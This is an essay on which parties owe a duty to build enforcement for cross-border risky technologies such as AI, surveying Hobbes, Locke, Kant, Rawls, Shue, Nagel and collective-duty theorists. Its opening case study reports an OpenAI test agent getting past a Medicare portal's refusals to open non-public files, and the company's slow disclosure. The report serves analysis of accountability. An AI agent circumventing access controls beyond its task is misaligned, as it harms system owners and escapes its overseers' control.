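# Who Has the Duty to Create Enforcement for Risky Technologies When There Is No Global Enforcer

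## The question and the terms it needs

Some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, ozone-depleting chemicals and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), can harm people far from where they are made or used. A national government can set safety rules for such a technology and punish those who break them, but only as far as its own law reaches, and no world authority does the same for everyone. The question, which is partly moral and partly legal, is whether anyone has a duty to create an enforcing system, and if so, who. An enforcing system is the set of bodies and procedures that together make a rule effective, and it need not be a single authority.

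### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased AI model as an agent, which means it could use the internet and work through many steps on its own. Its task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal and opened files that were not meant to be public. This happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

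OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs for behaviour similar to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August. About four weeks later, on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the message a day and a half later, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts".

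A parliamentary inquiry in Sydney took up the matter on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened with an apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as entirely normal. That is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare described in documents that came out two months later.

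On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, published the 18 recommendations of the government's own review and accepted all of them, but he withheld its findings, as the incident blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The recommendations ask the government to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, protections for developers who disclose incidents, and a new criminal offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Marles said the unpublished report showed that Australia's cyber defences were very good, but nobody outside government can check that claim.

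### What enforcement consists of

Enforcement has four parts: a rule, monitoring to find out what people do, adjudication to judge whether someone broke the rule, and a sanction that penalizes whoever did. The portal case involved all four, with a different result for each.

Australia's cyber crime law prohibits computer intrusion, as ITPro points out. But the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), reported that it was unclear whether the agent's intrusion broke any Australian law. Whether a break-in is illegal often depends on what a person knew or intended, and no person intended this one. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, evidently had this in mind when he said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". There also seems to have been no rule requiring anyone to tell the victim.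 OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, both acknowledged in parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech public television report that draws on Reuters.

OpenAI did the monitoring itself. It held the records of what its agent had done and decided to search them, and the agency's security team began work on the break-in only after reading OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic, a competitor, told the hearing it had gone through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That may well be true, but it also depends on a company's review of its own records.

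Australia has police, prosecutors and courts for adjudication, but none of them took up the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the federal police as saying they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The inquiry in Sydney could question Kwon but could not convict anyone.

Because there was no judgment, there was no sanction beyond embarrassment. The government now plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties, under a law it wants to bring to parliament in 2027. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks that the companies are too rich for fines to hurt and that the people who run them should be criminally liable.

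Within one country, the parts needed for enforcement existed or the legislature could create them. They failed where the law had not anticipated an agent of this kind or where nobody used them. The position between countries is different. OpenAI has its headquarters in the United States, which makes the United States its host state, meaning the state where a developer is based and whose law binds it. American authorities can reach the company's staff and records, but they decide for themselves whether a break-in at a foreign statistics portal deserves their attention. Australia can't send its police to search a server in California, but it can legislate about what happens to computers in Australia and attach conditions to doing business there. The planned standards would be such conditions, applying to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country.

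### What "no global enforcer" means

International law can exist without a global enforcer. Australia and the United States both belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that requires its members to outlaw deliberate unauthorised access to computers and to help one another investigate it. This rule comes close to covering the portal case. But the treaty leaves policing, trial and punishment to each member state, and a state that never joined has no obligations under it.

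International courts have a similar limit. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes only between states, and only where both have accepted its authority in some form, so it could not try OpenAI. The UN Security Council comes closest to a body that can command every state, since its binding resolutions hold for all UN members whether they agree or not. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. A few basic prohibitions, such as the one on genocide, also bind states that never signed anything. Outside such exceptions, a state takes on an international obligation by agreeing to it, and can usually decline. Consent is hard to get even for statements without legal force. More than 20 countries, including Australia, have called for AI to stay under human direction and control, according to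 Dynamic Business' trade article *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, and neither the United States nor China has signed the call.

"No global enforcer" means that no body has standing authority to monitor, judge, and penalize all developers and states even without their consent or that of their governments.

### Kinds of duty

Suppose that OpenAI had duties to keep its test agent out of other people's computers and to tell Services Australia promptly when it failed. These are first-order duties, meaning duties to act safely oneself. A second-order duty is a duty to bring about conditions in which others fulfil their first-order duties. If OpenAI ought to help establish a reporting system that binds every developer, it has a second-order duty. Kwon told the inquiry that his company would support compulsory disclosure, which is at least a gesture toward helping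 establish such a system.

A party can meet one of these duties and neglect the other. If Anthropic's statement about its transcripts is accurate, the company has done nothing wrong to Australian government websites, but we can still ask whether it owes any effort towards a system that would catch the next developer whose agent breaks in. Most of the difficulties below concern second-order duties, because a developer can decide alone to contain its own agents, while an enforcement system needs many parties to act.

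A further set of terms concerns why a particular agent has a duty, whatever the duty asks for.

- A special duty arises from something particular about the agent, such as having created a risk or made a promise. OpenAI owes Australia an explanation, which Anthropic does not, because it was OpenAI's agent that got in.
- An institutional duty comes with being a certain institution or holding a certain office. Services Australia has to secure the portal because it is the agency in charge of it, whoever attacks.
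- A residual duty falls to further agents when nobody was assigned a task or when those who were assigned it fail. Had OpenAI stayed silent, an outside security researcher who came across traces of the break-in would have had a residual duty to warn the agency.

One agent can have duties on more than one of these grounds. If Albanese has promised to create a regulator, he has a duty to do so because of his promise as well as his office.

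Philosophers, especially since Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century, also distinguish perfect duties from imperfect ones, and this distinction complicates the whole subject. A perfect duty requires a specific act, often owed to a specific party. The usual example is repaying a debt, where the debtor cannot choose the sum or the creditor. An imperfect duty, such as helping people in need, requires a person to adopt an aim but leaves some choice about how, when and how far to pursue it. A person who gives to one hospital and not another wrongs nobody, but a person who never helps anyone fails in the duty.

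OpenAI's duty to warn Services Australia looks like a perfect duty, because it required one specific act, one agency was entitled to it, and Albanese could complain that it took "way too long". But nobody had set a time limit. Kwon said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should have talked to more people about how to do so. A legal deadline for reporting would settle how soon a warning is due. Institutions often make vague duties more precise in this way, by specifying when they must be fulfilled and to whom they are owed.

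A duty to "help create institutions" appears to be an imperfect duty. A developer might discharge it by lobbying for a reporting law, paying for independent testing, opening its records to inspectors, or pressing its host state to negotiate a treaty. No specific one of these seems to be owed, and no single party can demand it. An agent that does very little can therefore nearly always point to something it has done. OpenAI could point to Kwon's support for compulsory disclosure, though expressing that support required almost nothing of the company. The government's position is similarly loose, because it accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting, which it could do for years.

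This does not make the duty optional, and parts of it may be firmer than the rest. For instance, obstructing other people's efforts to build an enforcing system looks like a definite wrong even if no particular contribution is required. But making a vague duty definite normally requires someone with the authority to specify who does what by when, and the duty was supposed to create that kind of authority.

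### Four kinds of agent, and what they compete for

Four kinds of agent are the main candidates for the duty, and each competes with others of its kind.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, compete for customers and revenue. A developer that slows its testing to watch its agents more closely loses time, and its rivals don't have to do the same. States compete for economic and military power, and a state that restrains its own developers may worry about what developers elsewhere will do in the meantime. Some of these developers and states might accept a common rule if they could trust the others to keep it. The lack of that trust is known as the assurance problem.

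Auditors examine a developer's models or safety practices from outside. Private auditors compete for clients, so if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict one can lose the contract to a lenient one. Australia intends to avoid this by giving the assessments to its AI Safety Institute, which is part of a government department. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, has asked where people skilled enough to do the work will come from.

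Regulators write and apply detailed rules under powers that a state gives them. They compete for investment less directly, through their governments. Albanese's government is drafting penalties for AI companies while encouraging them to train their models in Australia. The government believes that local training would give its authorities more "access and influence" with the companies, and a company with staff and servers in the country is easier to investigate than one without. But a company that can train its models in many places can also demand concessions in return for coming. AI companies have asked Australia to loosen its copyright law so that they can train on books and music, and so far the government has refused.

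## Why there is a duty to create an enforcer at all

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have argued about why people living without a government, in what they called the state of nature, ought to set one up. They mostly had individuals in mind, but several noticed that states and the companies based in them are in a similar position toward one another. Some of their arguments don't apply to states because they rest on facts that are true only of individuals. Others show that an enforcer would be useful, but not that anyone has a duty to create one.

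### Hobbes: no duty to comply alone

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in body and mind. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with allies, so nobody can rely on their own strength to stay safe. He concludes that it is rational to follow certain rules, which he calls laws of nature, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements.

Chapter 15 contains his best-known claim about these laws. They always bind the conscience, meaning that everyone must want them to take effect. They do not always require action. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would only make himself "a prey to others", and the point of the laws was to keep people alive. With what Hobbes had said in the two chapters before, this gives an argument for creating an enforcer:

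1. Everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it.
2. Peace depends on people keeping certain rules, but nobody has to keep them where doing so alone would mean ruin.
3. Only a common power that can punish violators makes it safe for everyone to keep the rules.
4. So everyone ought to be willing, when others are willing too, to give up enough liberty to set up such a power.

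The condition "when others are willing too" greatly weakens the conclusion. If each party waits for evidence that the others are willing, no one is obliged to act first, and Hobbes himself thinks that whoever performs first under an unenforced agreement is a fool. Treaties can partly solve this problem because many take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, so a state can commit early without carrying the burden alone.

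Hobbes' excuse for not complying is also narrower than people often think. It applies only when complying would ruin a party, and it lapses once that party has enough assurance that others will comply. OpenAI could not have used it to justify waiting four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, because an earlier email would have caused the company little more than some embarrassment.

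Hobbes did not think that states had to set up a power over themselves. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he writes that kings face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies, but that they protect their subjects' work and trade behind their borders, so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. This argument depends on borders actually protecting people, which was plausible when the main danger from abroad was an army. Border forts cannot stop radioactive fallout or software, so Hobbes' reason for exempting states no longer holds for technologies whose harms cross borders this way.

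### Locke: judges in their own case

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a milder state of nature. People there are free and equal, and nobody has more authority than anybody else. A law of nature forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke reasons that this law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it. Since all are equal, he concludes that everyone must have the right to enforce it, for example by punishing a thief.

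So Locke's state of nature already has enforcement, but it works badly. People favour themselves and their friends when they judge their own disputes, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. In Chapter 9 of the book, Locke presents government as the remedy because it supplies what they lack: a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out the judge's sentence.

This describes the Medicare case better than Hobbes does. Nobody was fighting for survival, but OpenAI and Anthropic each reviewed their own conduct, so neither was an impartial judge, though either may have judged fairly.

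It is hard to show that the inconvenience of having no enforcer gives anyone a duty to create one. Locke holds that people leave the state of nature only by their own consent, and that they do so to be better protected. He observes that the rulers of independent governments are in a state of nature with one another, but he doesn't say that they must leave it. On this reading, people have a right and a good reason to create a common judge, but they wrong nobody if they don't.

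In chapter 2, Locke says that everyone ought to preserve the rest of mankind as much as they can when their own survival is not at stake. If biased private judgement leaves people badly protected from a dangerous technology, and a common judge would protect them better, then those who can help establish one without endangering themselves ought to do so. Locke never draws this conclusion about states, but it relies only on his premises and the factual claim that a common judge would protect people better.

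### Kant and Kavka: disagreement among well-meaning people

Immanuel Kant's argument is meant to hold even if we had better people or more responsible companies, so calling for them doesn't answer it as it might answer Hobbes and Locke. He gives the argument in sections 41 to 44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), titled *The Science of Right* in an older English translation.

Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, reads Kant's argument for a state as resting on problems with people holding rights against one another without public law, rather than on "empirical defects" such as selfishness or limited knowledge. Ripstein identifies three such problems. First, a person who claims land puts everyone else under a duty to keep off it, but no one has the authority to bind their equals on their own. Second, no one has any assurance that others will respect their claims, and without that assurance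 no one has to respect the claims of others. Third, when two people disagree about a boundary, neither one's opinion outranks the other's. A state deals with these problems through a legislature, an executive and courts.

In outline:

1. People who cannot avoid affecting one another have rights against one another.
2. Without public law, each can act only on a private judgement of what those rights are, and nobody's private judgement has authority over anyone else.
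3. Choosing to remain in that condition means holding others subject to one's private judgement, which wrongs them even if no one has yet come to harm.
4. So people who cannot avoid affecting one another must enter a condition of public law together.

Set out like this, the argument looks more like a proof than Kant may have intended. *The Postulate of Public Right*, a recent Cambridge study, emphasises that he treats the conclusion as a postulate of practical reason, roughly a principle we have to accept if rights are to make sense at all. Either way, the duty applies even if no one has misbehaved.

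Kant thought people could not avoid one another because the earth is a globe of limited size. Technology has made this much more pressing, since a test in the United States can now lead to a break-in in Australia. The problem of private judgement also applies here. A company and an Australian agency may disagree about how much testing the company owes to strangers before it releases an agent onto the internet, and neither's judgement has authority over the other's.

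One difficulty is that Kant's argument concerns acquired rights, such as property and contract. Another is that most people would say they need no legislature to know that poisoning a neighbour is wrong. They are right about poisoning, but much less so about a one-in-a-million chance of it, where honest people disagree about what they may do. Risky technologies mostly raise questions of this second sort.

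The other difficulty is that Kant asks for less among states than among individuals. Section 44 mentions peoples and states as well as individuals, but later in the book he asks only for a league without sovereign power that its members can dissolve, partly because he thinks a single world state would be too large to govern. If size is the real reason, his argument still supports as much common law among states as they can make work. It supports less if he thinks states are not under the same duty as individuals because they already have legal orders of their own.

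Gregory Kavka's *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion without Kant's theory of rights. Kavka starts from James Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. He imagines people who always do what they sincerely believe to be right but have only limited knowledge, as all humans do. They will disagree about facts and about how to weigh competing values. When each pursues the good as they see it, they can block one another as thoroughly as selfish people do, and sometimes end up with a result they all consider morally worse than one they could have reached together.

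This could happen among AI developers. Suppose each of five companies honestly believes it is the most careful of the five, and concludes that it ought to stay ahead so that a careless rival does not set the pace. All five would then speed up out of conscience, so better motives would not help.

Kavka shows that even morally perfect people would need a government, but this doesn't establish that anyone has a duty to create one. Such people would have some use for penalties as well as an arbitrator, because a person of conscience may defy a ruling that seems seriously wrong, and the others, knowing this, can't be sure that the ruling will hold.

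### Rawls: a duty with a cost limit

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls states that people have a duty to help create just institutions. This is part of the natural duty of justice, which everyone has whether or not they have promised anything or hold any office. The duty of justice requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to further just arrangements that do not exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves".

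Rawls argues for this in section 51 using the original position, his device for testing principles by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. People in that position would want just institutions to last. If the duty to support such institutions depended on consent or benefit, nobody could be sure who was bound, and public confidence would suffer. So they would choose a duty that holds for everyone.

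Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, calls Rawls's arguments "sketchy" and unsatisfactory. This criticism is fairest when applied to the duty to create institutions. The reasoning about confidence gives people much more reason to support institutions they already have than to build new ones, because it is hard to undermine confidence in a regulator that nobody has set up.

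Rawls gives two different limits on how much the duty can cost. In section 19 he excuses people when the cost would be too much, but in section 51 he asks for help only when the cost is little. Lobbying for a reporting law costs a rich company little, so it falls within both limits. Delaying a new model by six months costs a lot, though perhaps not too much if the danger is great, so the company might have a duty to delay under section 19 but not under section 51. Rawls doesn't settle which limit a company should use. Laura Valentini argues that the duty weakens further when others do not comply.

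Rawls's principles of justice apply to the basic structure of a single society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions. A system that checks AI models across thirty countries is very different. Extending the duty to such a system is reasonable if we think people owe each other protection across borders as well as within them, but the argument then depends mainly on that belief.

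### Shue: what a right to security requires

Henry Shue's account of rights explains why there is a duty to create an enforcer. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he defines a moral right as a basis for demanding that society guarantee something against standard threats. A right to security therefore requires some arrangement that makes attack unlikely, even for a person lucky enough not to be attacked.

Shue derives from this three duties that go with every basic right: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived by others, and to aid those who have been deprived. The duty to protect includes enforcing the first duty and designing institutions that don't create strong incentives to violate it.

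Shue's article *Mediating Duties* (1988) argues that even a right to be left alone requires a community, usually a state, to protect individuals from each other. This protection takes money and labour, contrary to the common view that rights against interference cost nothing because they only require others to hold back. Shue argues that people have a right to physical security, and that this right includes protection as well as the good behaviour of others. Since protection against some threats is impossible without institutions that nobody has yet built, Shue concludes that people have an indirect duty to design and create them.

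The strength of this argument depends on which right is in danger. It is strong for technologies that can kill people and gets weaker as the likely harm gets smaller, which seems right. A reactor accident would plainly threaten people's basic rights, but the Medicare break-in did little direct harm, and it would be a stretch to say that it threatened anyone's basic rights.

Shue's point about incentives also means that more things count as protection. For example, the Australian government's review recommended protections for developers who disclose incidents. A company that expects punishment for an honest report has a reason to keep quiet, and a rule that treats early disclosure leniently weakens that reason.

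Corinna Mieth, a political philosopher at Bochum, asks whether individuals have duties to institutionalise rights where existing institutions are bad. She argues that a duty is not weak merely because it is positive, a duty to act rather than refrain. Its strength depends on how basic the goods at stake are and on how well specified the duty is, including whether it is feasible, determinate, efficient and affordable. Existing institutions partly determine how well specified a duty is. This is awkward for Shue's indirect duties, because where no institutions exist, a duty to build the first one will be poorly specified even if a great deal depends on it.

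### The argument from risk

A risky activity usually harms nobody. If a company releases a dangerous product and, by luck, nobody is injured, has it wronged the people it endangered?

In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff survey views on when it is permissible to expose other people to risk. Most of the views they discuss try to avoid two results. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. But judging risks only by whether total expected benefits exceed total expected harms could leave a few people bearing the danger so that others benefit.

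One of these is due to the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A driver endangers pedestrians, but the pedestrians live under the same system of licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and they get ambulances and deliveries out of it. This leads to an argument about enforcement:

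1. A party may impose a serious risk on people without their consent only as part of a fair system of precaution.
2. A system in which some take precautions and others ignore them at will is not fair, so the system needs some way of making its rules effective.
3. Whoever develops a technology that could seriously harm people abroad imposes such a risk on them.
4. So the developer must either stop or see to it that a system covering those people comes into being.

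After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British authorities restricted the sale of sheep from upland Welsh farms where fallout had contaminated the grass. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors and got none of the electricity, so their case could not have met any version of Hansson's condition.

The first premise is the most open to doubt. Under contractualism, another family of views in the survey, a risk is permissible if no affected person could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. A developer who took extreme care might meet that standard with no system around it. The premise also seems to imply that every new technology is wrong at its start, since the first motorists drove before there were licences. A defender can reply that the premise covers only serious risks. A slow car on an empty road endangered a few people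 nearby, and the law had time to catch up. Nobody can count on having that time with a technology whose first bad accident could be very large.

Even if the premise holds, it follows only that a developer must either stop or help create an enforcer. A developer that stops has no duty to help build an institution. A country that neither builds the technology nor hosts anyone who does imposes no risk, so it has no duty under this argument.

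### Nagel: no justice without a sovereign

The most serious opposing view is Thomas Nagel's, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Nagel agrees with Hobbes that justice depends on the coordinated conduct of a great many people. Even well-motivated individuals can't produce that conduct by themselves, because each needs assurance that they are part of a system that works. He thinks only central law with a monopoly on force can provide that assurance, even in a community devoted to justice, since a few defectors can bring the system down. Until there is a sovereign, people who want justice can only wish for it and be ready to support just institutions if these become possible.

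That much is compatible with a duty to work for a global sovereign. Cosmopolitans, who hold that we owe fairness to every human being, regard separate states as an unfortunate obstacle to it. Nagel finds the choice difficult but tentatively favors what he calls the political conception. On this view, the state creates the duty of justice rather than serving one that already existed, because it coerces its citizens in their own name, which makes them both subject to the law and responsible for it. Immigration rules, for example, can change a foreigner's whole life, but the state doesn't ask foreigners to accept those rules as their own, so it doesn't owe them the justification it owes citizens.

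Nagel adds that nobody has a duty to enter into the relation that gives rise to these obligations, just as nobody has a duty to marry and have children. In his view, we owe humanitarian help to anyone in extreme need, whether or not we share a sovereign with them, and that need depends on how badly off they are rather than how they compare with others.

Applied to AI, the objection would be that Australians and OpenAI's engineers share no sovereign. If an American model caused a disaster in Sydney, Americans would owe Australians help, but not an equal voice in how much risk is acceptable or a new body that would give them one. The objection would add that a body with the power to bind every state would be a world government, which is a lot to demand for the sake of product safety.

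This is a strong argument, but Nagel limits it to social and economic justice, setting aside war crimes and the most basic human rights. He holds that some negative rights, including the right to bodily integrity, do not depend on shared institutions, and that states have a claim to be left alone only if they do not harm others. Dying in another country's reactor accident is surely a matter of bodily integrity, not unequal income. The duty not to harm foreigners therefore still holds, and so does Shue's question of what protecting the right to bodily integrity requires.

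Nagel's view does threaten the argument from risk, because the argument's first premise depends on the idea of fairness. Who pays for inspections, and how much risk poor countries should accept from a technology that mostly enriches others, are questions about how people stand relative to one another. If such questions have no answer without a sovereign, no system of precaution between countries could be fair or unfair, and the argument loses its first premise.

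Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006) reply in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?") by distinguishing two claims. Weak statism is the view that people owe each other equality only if they share a state, while strong statism is the view that without a shared state they owe each other nothing beyond humanitarian aid. Nagel's argument depends on the strong claim, which Cohen and Sabel think is false. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization make rules that countries cannot realistically avoid, and people who live under those rules can at least demand a hearing, reasons, and some weight for their interests. They are owed more than humanitarian aid, though less than citizens owe each other. A system of precaution would need about this much fairness, so the argument from risk can proceed on those terms.

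A. J. Julius's paper *Nagel's Atlas* goes further, starting from the same basic assumptions as Nagel but concluding that the boundaries of justice are global, according to Harry Brighouse's 2005 blog post of the same name. One of Julius's objections is that if rulers owe justice only to people in whose name they act, a tyrant who doesn't claim to represent his subjects would owe them less than a government that at least pretends to, which seems backwards.

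Attila Mraz, in a thesis for Central European University, disputes the claim that nobody has to enter the relation. Nagel accepts that people have moral reasons to stay out of the state of nature. Mraz argues that, given those reasons, Nagel has no ground for denying a duty to establish a global political community. The comparison with marriage looks weak because countries that share an atmosphere or a computer network can't leave each other alone the way two unmarried people can.

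### Enforcement or only help

A developer could meet a duty to help by publishing its safety research, warning others about a flaw, or paying for a hospital's computer defences, but none of this would stop a rival that ignores the research. Whether the arguments above support a duty to do more depends on their reasons for concluding that help is not enough.

Hobbes's and Kant's arguments both specifically require enforcement. Hobbes argues that complying is safe only when people expect violators to be punished, while Kant argues that rights need a public judge and an assurance that others will respect them. Kant's duty is more demanding because it does not lapse when others are unwilling. Shue explicitly lists enforcement among the things a right requires, and his argument does not depend on Hobbes's gloomy view of people or Kant's theory of property. Shue's is probably the best single argument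 for technologies that can kill people in other countries, and Kavka explains why it applies to careful companies as well as reckless ones.

Locke's premises, combined with the duty to preserve mankind, imply a duty to create an impartial judge first, and penalties only to the extent that the judge needs them. The argument from risk also implies a duty to create enforcement, but only for those who impose the risk and choose to continue imposing it.

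Taken alone, Rawls's natural duty is a limited duty to help bring about just arrangements. But in his discussion of the rule of law, Rawls also says that even people who share a sense of justice may suspect one another of cheating, and that a public system of penalties removes the reason for that suspicion. If he is right, any just arrangement for a dangerous technology will include enforcement, so helping to bring it about means helping to build an enforcer. The duty may still require only a little help if doing more would be too great a burden.

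Nagel's humanitarian duty is the least demanding. It covers relief after an accident and, on a generous reading, easy measures to prevent one, since it would be strange to owe people rescue but not a warning. A state could meet that duty by sending doctors and sharing what it knows, without agreeing to inspections of its own laboratories.

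## Who can hold the duty before any organised body exists

Suppose there is a duty to create enforcement, at least for technologies that can kill people in other countries. It is surprisingly hard to say who has it:

1. If there is a duty to create a worldwide enforcing system, someone must have that duty.
2. No person, company or state can create such a system alone. It would take a body able to coordinate all of them.
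3. No such body exists.
4. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, a principle that philosophers shorten to "ought implies can".
5. So nobody has the duty, and the duty does not exist.

The replies depend on the distinction between group agents and unorganised groups. A group agent is an organised body, such as a company or a state, that can decide and act as one. An unorganised group, such as all AI companies or all of humanity, has no shared procedure for making decisions. The groups large enough to create worldwide enforcement are all unorganised.

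### Held's bystanders

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines seven strangers in a subway car. One of them attacks the smallest and slowly strangles him. None of the other five could stop the attacker alone, but two or more acting together almost certainly could, without serious injury. They do nothing and the victim dies. Held thinks the five are morally responsible for failing to act as a group, even though they had never been one.

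Anyone in the subway car could see what to do. In another of Held's cases, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to get him out. We can't blame them for not following a particular plan, but Held thinks we may blame them for not organising themselves to choose one. Enforcement is more like the collapsed building, because states and companies that want a safer technology still disagree about what to build.

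Held attributes the responsibility to the collection of strangers. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, calls this imprecise, because only agents can have duties and the five passengers together are not an agent. Philosophers who share Held's verdict have since disagreed about exactly who had the duty.

### Humanity as the holder of the duty

In *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, Bill Wringe (2014) argues that an unorganised group can have a duty, even one as large as humanity. His example is a starving person in a failed state, whose neighbours are starving too and whose government has neither the food nor the control of its territory to help. If nobody has a duty to see that she is fed, she seems to have no right to food, and people would lose their rights just when they need them most. Wringe avoids this by making everyone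 alive, taken together, the "obligation-bearer of last resort". The same reasoning could cover a right to physical security, if a person's own government cannot protect her from a reactor or an AI model abroad.

One objection to giving humanity this duty is that humanity cannot act. Wringe replies that a group can have a duty as long as some agents are answerable for whether the group fulfils it, and that an unorganised group is capable of whatever it could do if it organised itself. Holly Lawford-Smith offers the German army as a counterexample. It could have overthrown Hitler if its members had organised, but she thinks it lacked the capacity because organising was not practically possible. Wringe answers that the army was still to blame as an institution, perhaps because of its structure or ethos. He may be right about the army, but this answer does not extend to humanity, which has no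 structure or ethos to blame.

Two principles connect humanity's duty to individual people. If humanity has a stringent duty that people are unlikely to fulfil spontaneously, each person ought to do what they can to promote forms of organisation that would make it possible to fulfil. Once a suitable organisation exists, each person ought to do what it needs from them. Wringe calls a duty stringent if neglecting it would lead to many significant violations of basic rights in Shue's sense. He requires stringency so that a duty not to drop litter can't commit anyone to promoting a world state. The resulting individual duties are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count in favour of acting but can be outweighed by other considerations.

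The principle about existing organisations could require people to support unjust ones. In *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, Wringe imagines that the only institutions able to prevent catastrophic climate change rely on forced labour. He replies that a serious injustice may outweigh the duty to support an institution, and tentatively adds a duty to make the institutions we take part in more just. Suppose the UN Security Council imposed safety rules on AI, but its permanent members could veto any that threatened them. Other countries would have some reason both to support the rules and to push for fairer ones.

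Schwenkenbecher thinks Wringe confuses humanity's duty to solve a problem with its members' duties to contribute. Wringe had compared humanity to children in a theatre, who ought to be quiet although their parents have to make sure they are. She answers that parents can have a duty to teach their children but not a duty that someone else be quiet, because "'ought' does not imply 'someone else can'". Wringe responds that the group's duty explains its members' duties without being identical to them. That would clear up the confusion, but it isn't obvious that we need a duty of humanity to explain its members' duties. A person's hunger, for example, already seems a good enough reason for each of us to help organise a way of feeding her.

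### Duties that several agents hold jointly

Schwenkenbecher's own view is that people can hold a duty jointly, which falls between giving it to a group and dividing it among individuals. In her example, five passers-by come upon a car accident. Two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. Nobody could have saved the driver alone, so nobody had an individual duty to do it. She concludes that the five had the duty together without becoming a new agent, just as two people can dance together without becoming one.

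Her later work sets four conditions for a joint duty, which she restates with Niels de Haan. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher, in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, describe agents who deliberate conscientiously. Such agents jointly have a duty to do something if:

- each has reason to believe that this joint option is the morally best one;
- each has reason to consider what they could do together, and not only what they could do alone;
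- each has reason to work out their own part from the joint option, and is able to;
- together they are capable of doing it.

Schwenkenbecher thinks humanity fails these conditions because eight billion people can't form a common goal or judge whether the others will do their part. She says this is an empirical point, not a conceptual one. Smaller groups within humanity may therefore have joint duties to deal with global problems.

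### Duties to form a body that can act

Other philosophers hold that only agents have duties and that no duty is ever joint in this way. They need to say which groups are agents. Toni Erskine's work on institutional moral agents, which began with a 2001 article on states, gives four criteria. The group must have an identity that doesn't depend on who its members are, have a procedure for making decisions, persist over time, and see itself as a unit. Most states and large companies meet these criteria. Erskine is more doubtful about "quasi-states", which other countries legally recognise but which can barely govern. We could not blame such a state for failing to inspect a laboratory if it had no working inspectorate or police.

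Erskine thinks the United Nations can be a moral agent too. If so, there is already a worldwide body that could have the duty to create enforcement. But its duties extend only as far as its abilities, and the Security Council veto limits those severely.

Stephanie Collins argues that when only a group agent could solve a serious problem and none exists, the individual agents have "collectivization duties", which are duties to take steps towards forming one. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, describe a poor community of a hundred people after an earthquake. Ten have lost everything, and none of the other ninety can do much for them alone. The ninety can discharge their duties in four steps:

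1. **Signal willingness.** Each tells the others that they will help to set up a relief body if they can reasonably believe that the others will too.
2. **Respond to the others.** Once a person has good reason to believe that the others are willing, their own offer is no longer conditional and they have to act on it.
3. **Form the body.** They might choose a board of five that decides by consensus, and agree to let its decisions guide their own.
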